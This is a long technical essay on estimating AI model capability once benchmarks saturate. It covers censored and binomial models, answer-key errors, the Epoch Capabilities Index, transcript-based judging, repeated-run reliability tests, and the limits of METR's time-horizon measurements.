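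A simple Tobit model can give biased estimates when it compares gains between groups that started at different levels. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found this in simulations of patients' well-being before and after joint surgery, which tested whether the benefit depended on body mass. A multilevel version, which follows each patient through time, was unbiased when there were three measurements per patient. An analyst who compares the gains of two AI developers faces the same problem, since the developers seldom start from the same score.

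On real data nobody knows the true answer, and a large correction isn't necessarily accurate. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the top of the seven-point scale. The estimated effect of mood before class rose from 0.28 in the usual multilevel model to 0.63 in a Tobit model. But the Tobit model handled repeated ratings by the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole change.

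A chart of leading AI models is also harder to repair than the data in these studies. In the simulation with the lowest ceiling, 57% of people still scored below it on the fifth test, so the analysis could locate the middle of the group from their scores and estimate the rest by assuming a normal curve. When every leading model of the past year is at the ceiling, there are no such scores to use for that year. An analyst could add smaller and weaker models released that year, but would then have to assume that the leaders improved at the same rate.

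### A better model for accuracy

Accuracy doesn't behave quite like a Tobit outcome. The Tobit score rises in a straight line and then stops at c, while accuracy levels off gradually as only the hardest valid items remain. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, compare a gradual maximum to the speed of light, which an object can approach but which no sum of slower speeds ever reaches. A "Tobit maximum", by contrast, can be reached by adding two smaller amounts. They cite an earlier work on measurement theory that reports no known real quantity of this second kind.

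On a test with a ceiling of 94%, a Tobit analysis treats a score of 93% as an exact measurement of ability, even though a large rise in ability would add at most one point. It also assumes that no score can exceed 94%, although a perfect model can get 95% by luck.

A binomial model avoids both problems. If a model passes k of n items,

k ~ Binomial(n, s)

s = (1 − ε)σ(θ) + εm

σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

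Here θ is the model's ability, expressed as the log-odds of passing a valid item, and σ(θ) is the corresponding probability. An ability of 0 means 50% accuracy on valid items, 3 means 95% and 4.5 means 99%. The formula for s is the earlier score formula with σ(θ) in place of accuracy on valid items. As θ grows, s approaches the answer-key ceiling without passing it, though k can still exceed the expected count by chance.

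The table applies this to a 200-item test in which 6% of the items are bad and m is zero. The last column shows the result if an analyst assumes the key is perfect. Brackets show 95% intervals, which include all abilities that fit the score nearly as well as the best-fitting one.

| Items passed | Ability, with a ceiling of 94% | Ability, assuming a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (75%) | 1.4 (1.0 to 1.8) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.4) |
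| 176 (88%) | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.8) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) |
| 186 (93%) | 4.5 (2.9 to no limit) | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2) |
| 190 (95%) | no limit (3.5 to no limit) | 2.9 (2.4 to 3.6) |

At a score of 75%, the ceiling makes little difference. At 93%, the interval has no upper limit, because a model with unlimited ability would have an expected score of 94%, and 186 passes are 84% as likely under unlimited ability as under the best estimate. The result is again a lower bound, but the change happens gradually as scores approach the ceiling, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which scores count as being at it. An analyst who assumes a perfect answer key gets a narrow interval that barely overlaps the correct one.

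An analyst who doesn't know ε exactly can give it a prior based on an audit. Suppose 3%, 6% and 9% are equally likely. After averaging over the three, a score of 186 supports a perfect model and a model that passes 96% of valid items almost equally (the ratio is 1.02 to 1). The score would favor the weaker model if 3% of items were bad, and the perfect model if 9% were. The hit rate m needs a prior too. If it is 0.5 rather than zero, the best estimate of ability for 186 passes falls from 4.5 to 3.1.

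In a Bayesian analysis, the upper end of the interval for ability θ reflects the choice of prior rather than the score. The likelihood is almost flat beyond a certain ability, so a prior that treats all values of θ as equally likely puts infinite weight on arbitrarily high ability and gives no usable answer. The analyst therefore has to choose a prior that favours moderate values.

The prior on ε should come from people who checked the items rather than from the scores. If several generations of models all score about 93%, a program that fits the abilities and ε together can explain the flat line by a low ceiling. But the scores favor that explanation only if we also assume that ability kept rising, and we can't assume that when testing whether progress has slowed.

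The item curves in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* give some support to the formula for s, which describes a benchmark made of ordinary items and a remainder with flat curves. Many items had an upper limit near 1, while a second group, judged mislabelled, had limits near the pass rate of a very weak model.

The binomial count also assumes that the n results are independent, which fails when a model attempts the same items several times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) model repeated attempts at software tasks by letting the success probability for each pair of system and task vary around the fitted curve's prediction, which makes the count beta-binomial. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task, the variance of the number of successes in r runs is 1 + (r − 1)ρ times the binomial value. With eight runs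 and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is about three times as large. An analyst who treated eight runs of a 200-item test as 1,600 independent results would get intervals that are far too narrow, and might report a firm upper limit on ability that the data don't support.

### Use on AI benchmarks

There seems to be no published Tobit analysis of AI benchmark scores, so the method comes from economics, medicine and psychology. Some AI research uses parts of the idea. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) projects how far accuracy on six benchmarks would rise if a sampling process continued indefinitely. Its rule was to report a projected limit only for curves that had levelled off, and to report any curve that was still rising as a "censored lower bound". All the curves had levelled off, so none was reported as censored. The paper also stresses that each limit applies only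 to that sampling process and not to every possible prompt.

The closest relative is the method that Ho and colleagues use to merge many benchmarks into one scale. They start from the assumption that accuracy rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, which is the Tobit shape, and then smooth the corners into an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. They mention in a footnote that errors in a benchmark could make scores level off below 100%, but the main formula has no term for this. On a test with 6% bad items and an m of zero, it would interpret a score of 93% as the last column of the table does, at 2.6 instead of 4.5 units of log-odds. The damage to a model's overall capability estimate is smaller, because the estimate also draws on its scores on harder tests.

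## Measuring past the ceiling with other tests, transcripts and repeated runs

With censored regression, a score at the ceiling gives at most a lower limit on the model's ability. To learn more, analysts need new evidence, which can come from the model's results on harder tests, the record of how it solved the easy items, or repeated attempts at the same items.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

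The best-known capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), merges many benchmarks into one scale using the method of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' original data, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, had only 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores.

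Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curve, which relates a score to the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and the slope α. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Turned round, the formula converts a score s into a distance between the model and the test:

C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, so it is 20 points above A. B also scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty. C is therefore 40 points above A, although they took no test in common.

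Real scores never agree this neatly, so a program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The fit stays the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretches while the slopes shrink. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit is now Bayesian, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). It doesn't use release dates, so the index doesn't assume a steady trend as a Tobit line does.

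A saturated test adds little to the index because its curve is nearly flat at the top. Epoch AI compares two tests, both with a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A steep test separates models well, but only within a narrow range. On ARC-AGI, a rise in capability from 140 to 149 lifts the expected score from about 25% to 68%, while a rise from 165 to 174 lifts it only from 98.4% to 99.8%.

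The index also allows for noise in the scores. Its standard deviation is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ varies between benchmarks. If σ is 0.1, the middle of Epoch AI's starting assumption, the noise is about 9 points in the first case and up to 2.5 in the second. The gain is then nearly five times the noise in the middle of the curve, but only about half of it near the top.

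Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum. But a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, so the index still depends on a supply of unsaturated tests.

### When the curve stops short of 100%

Because the index's curve rises to 100%, bad items distort the capability that a score implies. The next table shows the size of this distortion for an invented test with the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI, where every correct response to the 6% of items that are bad is marked wrong.

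| True capability | Accuracy on valid items | Recorded score | Capability implied by a curve that reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 24% | 23% | 139.6 |
| 150 | 72% | 68% | 149.0 |
| 160 | 96% | 90% | 155.8 |
| 170 | 99% | 93% | 158.1 |

True capability rises by 10 points at each step, but the implied gains are 9.4, 6.8 and 2.3 points. An analyst with only this test would report a sharp slowdown.

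In the full index, results from other tests partly correct the error. If those results imply a capability of 170 for a model, its expected score on this test is 99.4%. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the recorded score is about four standard deviations below the expected score. The program can reduce this mismatch by lowering the model's estimated capability, flattening the test's curve or raising the test's noise, and it will probably do some of each.

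Lowering the estimated capability of strong models also lowers the estimated difficulty of every harder test linked to the scale through those models. In the three-model chain, 10% bad items in the easy test would shrink the distance between A and C from 40 points to 35, even if the hard test had no errors in its answer key.

When Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so a score of 52% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 91%. This correction is right if the error rate is accurate and models never pass a bad problem. But the 43% includes every problem that Epoch AI changed or removed. If only a third of all the problems were bad, the same score should become 78%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 91% and 78% changes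 the implied capability by nearly 11 points.

The correction also requires an audit, which many benchmarks lack. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The reviewers rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

A different problem is that a perfect score can hold down the capability estimate for a very strong model. The probability distribution in Epoch AI's model cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so the program changes such scores to 99.9% and treats them as exact measurements. On a test like ARC-AGI, with σ at 0.1, a score of 99.9% best fits a capability of about 166. A capability of 180 is only about a seventh as likely, because a model that strong should usually come even closer to 100%. If the program treated the score as "at least 99.9%", as a censored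 model would, 180 would be more than twice as likely as 166.

Such scores now occur on recent tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The index includes both benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the S-shaped curve. The two explained the data about equally well (87% and 86% of the variation in scores). But scores of 99% and 99.9% imply very different capabilities on the S-shaped curve and almost the same capability on the straight line, where a score of 100% sets no upper limit on it. The data available so far therefore can't settle how much capability a nearly perfect score reflects.

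### Scores and growth of the index

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate among non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

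The faster trend is a straight line through 13 record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to mid-November, it predicts a score of 168 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of that interval. This is some evidence of faster progress, though one model can't establish a new trend.

Individual scores are less certain than the smooth trend line makes them look. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals more than five months of progress at the current rate. Scores also move when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, while Mantell and Stewart list it at 166. Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the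 newest tests is especially uncertain, because few models have done well on them yet.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, but 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. As tests saturate, the top of the scale depends increasingly on whichever subjects still have hard tests. If most of those tests were in maths, a model that is unusually good at maths would seem more capable overall than it is.

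Ho and colleagues checked how often their method would report an acceleration that hadn't happened. In simulations with steady progress, it did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The simulated tests had no bad items, so these rates don't include false slowdowns of the kind in the table. On real data, the method estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations to investigate further.

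### What correct solutions reveal

Two models may solve the same item in very different ways. The difference shows in the transcript, which records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tests whether transcripts of correctly solved easy items can predict performance on harder ones.

The study groups models by the half-year of their release and uses the previous group as references to predict each group's abilities. An item counts as easy if the three strongest reference models all pass it. The study uses the other items only to measure each new model's ability, with item response theory. The prediction methods receive only correct transcripts from easy items, so they can't use a model's accuracy to predict its ability.

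The main experiment covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. Pairwise judging worked best. In this method, a language model compares two transcripts and decides which shows more ability. The study then uses the known abilities of the reference models to convert these decisions into an estimate of the target model's ability. The table gives the mean squared error of this method and of the study's baseline, which assumes no progress since the reference models.

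| Domain | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the squared error was 5.3 times lower than the baseline's, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or maths. Three other methods, including one that scored each transcript separately, had squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall.

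The baseline is also easy to beat, because its error equals however much models improved in half a year. A forecast that added the usual half-yearly gain would have been harder to beat and a better test of whether transcripts reveal a change of pace.

Much of the information came from the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The developers of many leading models don't release full reasoning, so outsiders have to judge without it. The researchers therefore tried the method on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all reasoning hidden. On coding tasks, the method still beat the baseline for all six.

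The method was less reliable in maths and science when the researchers applied it to other half-years from early 2024 onwards. In four of ten cases it did no better than the baseline. It failed worst in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In maths, the squared error was 0.24 for three conventional models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of the error.

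This weakness is serious for trend claims because a new way of solving problems can both speed up progress and make transcripts harder to compare with earlier ones. The judge failed on the same group of models where growth on the index starts to speed up. Someone who relied on the judge in early 2025 could have missed most of the jump in maths.

Wrong keys can also affect the check. An item with a wrong key ends up among the hidden items if the strongest reference models fail it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items: 800 valid and easy, 150 valid and hard, and 50 impossible to pass because of a wrong key. If the reference models pass only the easy items, the bad items make up 5% of the benchmark but 25% of the hidden part. Item response theory limits the damage, since an item that every model fails is rated extremely hard and provides little information about any model's ability. But if some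 models match a wrong key, the measured abilities that the study treats as true will be off. For Humanity's Last Exam, the study used a subset from the audit by Zhai and colleagues, which should reduce this problem.

### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Repeated runs can separate models that all score near 100% on a single attempt. If a model passes each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it passes 16 in a row with probability p¹⁶. This probability is 85% when p is 99% and 98% when p is 99.9%, so a difference of 0.9 points on one attempt becomes 13 points over 16.

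*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, applied this idea to questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The researchers gave each of 18 models four attempts at every prompt. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers to the four variants are correct.

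The top five models passed 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single attempt. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, which widened the spread from 2 points to 12. If failures were independent, a model that passed 97% on single attempts would pass only 61% of the families, so the failures must cluster on particular prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

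Such clustering can mean that the models have real weak spots, but bad items also produce it. Suppose a prompt has two defensible answers, the key accepts only one, and a model picks either with equal probability on each attempt. It matches the key at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, but on all four only 6% of the time. The fault would therefore barely lower a score that counts any success, but the whole family would nearly always fail under the strict measure.

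If 11 of the 544 prompts (2%) were ambiguous in this way, each in a different family, a perfectly reliable model would score 99% on single attempts but only about 92% on the strict measure. The best model's strict score was 92.4%, so a small share of ambiguous prompts could account for most of its shortfall, though this calculation doesn't show that the benchmark has any. The strict measure therefore needs a much cleaner answer key than ordinary accuracy does.

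The top five models all reached 100% on a lenient measure that doesn't require success every time. This makes it unlikely that any family is impossible to pass, but some could still be ambiguous.

Kelly and colleagues' method of choosing prompts could have increased the share of bad ones, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam could. They kept a candidate for the first prompt of a family only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and an ambiguous question would almost always meet that condition. But they also required these first prompts to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense. A reviewer will notice a wrong answer more easily when the question is about coffee mugs than when it is about virology.

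The selection also complicates comparisons over time. Questions were selected using the mistakes of the five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so at least one of them got each question wrong. Later models' mistakes played no part in the selection. A later model that was no more reliable would therefore probably score higher, and a trend line through the earlier and later scores would show progress that hadn't happened.

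### What each method assumes

| Method | New evidence | Main assumption | Effect of bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Scores on harder tests | One number describes a model's capability, and each test's curve has a known shape | Lower the top of a curve and can compress the scale above it |
| Transcript judging | How a model solves easy items | The link between style of solution and ability stays the same for new models | Distort the abilities used for calibration |
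| Repeated runs | How often a model fails easy items | Failures come from the model and not from the question or grader | One ambiguous variant can fail a whole family |

On the invented chemistry test from the first section, models C and D both scored 100% after the answer key was corrected, although D was much better at research-level problems. An index can separate them if both models, or others linked to them, have taken a harder chemistry test. A transcript judge can separate them without giving either model harder items, but it has to learn from earlier models whose ability on such items is known. As those earlier models age, new ones are more likely to work in ways the judge hasn't seen.

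Repeated runs don't require harder items, but they measure reliability. If C occasionally slips and D doesn't, enough attempts will show the difference. If both pass every first-year problem every time, further attempts give no reason to prefer D. A less capable model that never slips would rank above both if each of them slipped even once.

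## Time horizons when the longest tasks run out

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum. But METR can measure it only with tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and in 2026 METR began to run out of such tasks.

### Reading the horizon off a curve

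The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. Version 1.1 of the suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

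METR models the chance that an AI model passes a task of length t as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, and at the 80% horizon they are 4 to 1, which gives

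80% horizon = h/4^(1/β)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6, which means the curve is shallow.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks and runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

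### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a human an estimated 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's predicted success rate at 30 hours, based on its fitted curve, is still about 37%. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough that the model would nearly always fail them, so that part of the curve is an extrapolation.

This lack of data makes the confidence interval wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve each time. If the model passed most of the long tasks in a sample, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the end of the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take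 the 12-hour estimate literally.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite are that long. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of five tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 22 percentage points, so it could plausibly score 20% or 80% by chance. One broken task among the five would also limit every model to 80% at that length.

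METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as "nearly saturated". When METR added the Mythos result on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. "At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, like a score at the ceiling in a censored regression.

### Failures on easy tasks

When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends heavily on the model's results on the shortest tasks. In March 2026, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. The table shows approximate success rates calculated from the two pairs of horizons.

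| Task length | Curve fitted to the actual results | Curve after changing the short failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a failure on one of them sharply reduces the curve's likelihood. One failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% reduces it about as much as ten failures at a predicted 50%. Such failures therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower. Because the curve has only two parameters, it also becomes shallower among the longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain it, and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

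A mistake in METR's program had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026 the program penalised large values of β, a common technique (regularisation) for keeping estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A shallower curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model, which passes most of the suite, and shortens that of a weak model, which fails most of it. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the growth between weak and strong models.

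METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit was one of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same slope for all models. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. A shared slope makes sense for models whose horizons are near the suite's longest tasks, because the slope can be estimated from models with mid-range horizons, which have results on both sides of their 50% point.

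Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope gives better predictions, and improved them further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. For the strongest models, though, their curves are nearly the same as the simpler shared-slope curves.

### Broken tasks can lengthen a horizon

The fitting program treats a failure on an easy task the same way whether the model made a careless mistake or the task was broken. An answer-key error on a one-minute task can therefore change the estimate of how a model performs on day-long tasks. A key that rejects correct work can only lower the score on an ordinary benchmark, but it can raise a time horizon.

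For example, suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks lasting 1 minute, 15 minutes and 4 hours. A model has a true 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, so it passes 99.8%, 97% and 67% of the valid tasks, respectively. Now suppose 3% of the tasks in each group are broken and no model can pass them. The next table shows the horizons from a logistic curve fitted to the expected results, with and without an equally large group of 64-hour tasks.

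| Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No broken tasks | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 3% broken, longest tasks 4 hours | 11.9 hours | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 3% broken, 64-hour tasks added | 6.6 hours | 1 hour 9 minutes |

Without the 64-hour tasks, the broken tasks raise the 50% horizon by half. With them, the same share of broken tasks lowers it, because the curve must also fit many failures on long tasks. The 80% horizon falls in both cases. The suite without the 64-hour tasks resembles METR's suite when the strongest models are tested on it, and its estimates of 11.9 hours for the 50% horizon and 1 hour 13 minutes for the 80% horizon are close to those for Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that 3% of the tasks in METR's suite are broken, since careless mistakes by the model would have the same effect.

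An analyst who knew the share of broken tasks could multiply the whole curve by 0.97 and recover the true 8 hours. One of METR's alternative curves does this with a factor of 0.995, which METR based loosely on how often people fail trivial tasks. In the formula for the answer-key ceiling, this factor means that 0.5% of items are bad and no model passes them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is still about 11 hours with this correction, which is too small if the rate of unexplained failures is above 0.5%.

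Time horizons at high reliability levels are even more sensitive to faulty tasks. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study, points out that if faulty tasks made success level off at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far less than 1% of them faulty.

### Which tasks are in the suite

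METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any other, including the choice of curve. It recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, leaving out 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks in the RE-Bench collection. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems like these. Its high scores therefore seem genuine, but the measure is weak if so few tasks could account for almost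 five hours of the estimate.

The trend had shown the same sensitivity when METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With early models lower and later ones higher, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. However, the 95% intervals overlap widely (129–211 and 107–161 days), and the sets of models differed slightly.

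Some of the changes repaired faulty tasks. METR removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, about a third, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Some of the redefinitions may not have fixed a fault that affected results.

### Noise in the task lengths

The task lengths are also estimates. METR used tasks that several people completed to conclude that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. When no usable human time exists, a researcher estimates the length, and about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts halves the error on a logarithmic scale, but successful attempts are rare for long tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

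Errors in estimated task lengths make the tasks at the top of the list look longer than they are. Suppose 40 tasks truly take 4 hours, 10 truly take 16, and researchers estimate all the lengths. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and overestimates and underestimates are equally common, 10% are too high by more than a factor of 4. Four of the 4-hour tasks will then have estimates above 16 hours, as will five of the 16-hour tasks. Nearly half of the tasks estimated above 16 hours therefore take only 4, and a model that passes them gets credit for a longer horizon than it has shown.

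METR tested two corrections. The first was to cap all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. The second was simulation–extrapolation, or SIMEX, which measures what happens when the noise increases and then projects the effect backwards. METR made 200 copies of the data at each of several noise levels and calculated the horizons for every copy. It then fitted the curve

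H(λ) = H(0) × exp(κλ)

where H(0) is the original estimate, λ is the amount of added noise relative to the amount already present, and κ is the strength of the effect. At λ = 1 the data contain twice the original noise (measured as variance), and at λ = −1 they would contain none. The corrected horizon is therefore H(0) × exp(−κ).

For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average. Dividing the original 12-hour estimate by this factor gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. But the increase varied widely between individual copies, from zero to 150%. Dividing by 1 and by 2.5 gives a range from 12 hours to less than 5, which agrees with METR's conclusion that it can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

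After the correction, four different curves gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than before. On private tasks alone, the estimates ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. All four curves rely on the same assumptions about the noise and the same extrapolation beyond the available data, so they could agree and still be wrong.

Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimate in the opposite direction. If someone gives up on a task after 10 hours, their true completion time is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than 10 hours. METR leaves such attempts out, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for them and found that the horizons rose by 28–47%. For Claude Opus 4.6, this increase could roughly cancel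 the SIMEX correction, although nobody appears to have combined the two.

The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor does the same to every horizon, so the doubling time stays the same. Errors that affect only long tasks can change it. For example, a horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles about 5.6 times in two years. If the final estimate is twice as long as it should be, the horizon actually doubled about 4.6 times, or once every 160 days or so. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 in this way, because most of the longer tasks have no human times.

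### The longer suite of November 2026

METR's latest update (Kinniment et al., 20 November 2026) uses a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

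The new tasks raise the difficulty ceiling, but Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are as noisy as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10. It would also be a mistake to chart the 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview with the week for GPT-6 Astra and read the difference as progress, because the January revision changed some models' horizons by more than half without any change in the models.

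Some of the open-ended tasks have no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs were usable. The staff found none of them useful, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. There are only a few such tasks, so they provide little evidence of how fast models are improving at work that requires judgement.

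Time horizons can also be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Faisal cites a comparison by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. Naam estimated the horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or about 5 and 11 hours. Longer test tasks wouldn't remove this gap if it arises because everyday work is less clearly specified and harder to check.

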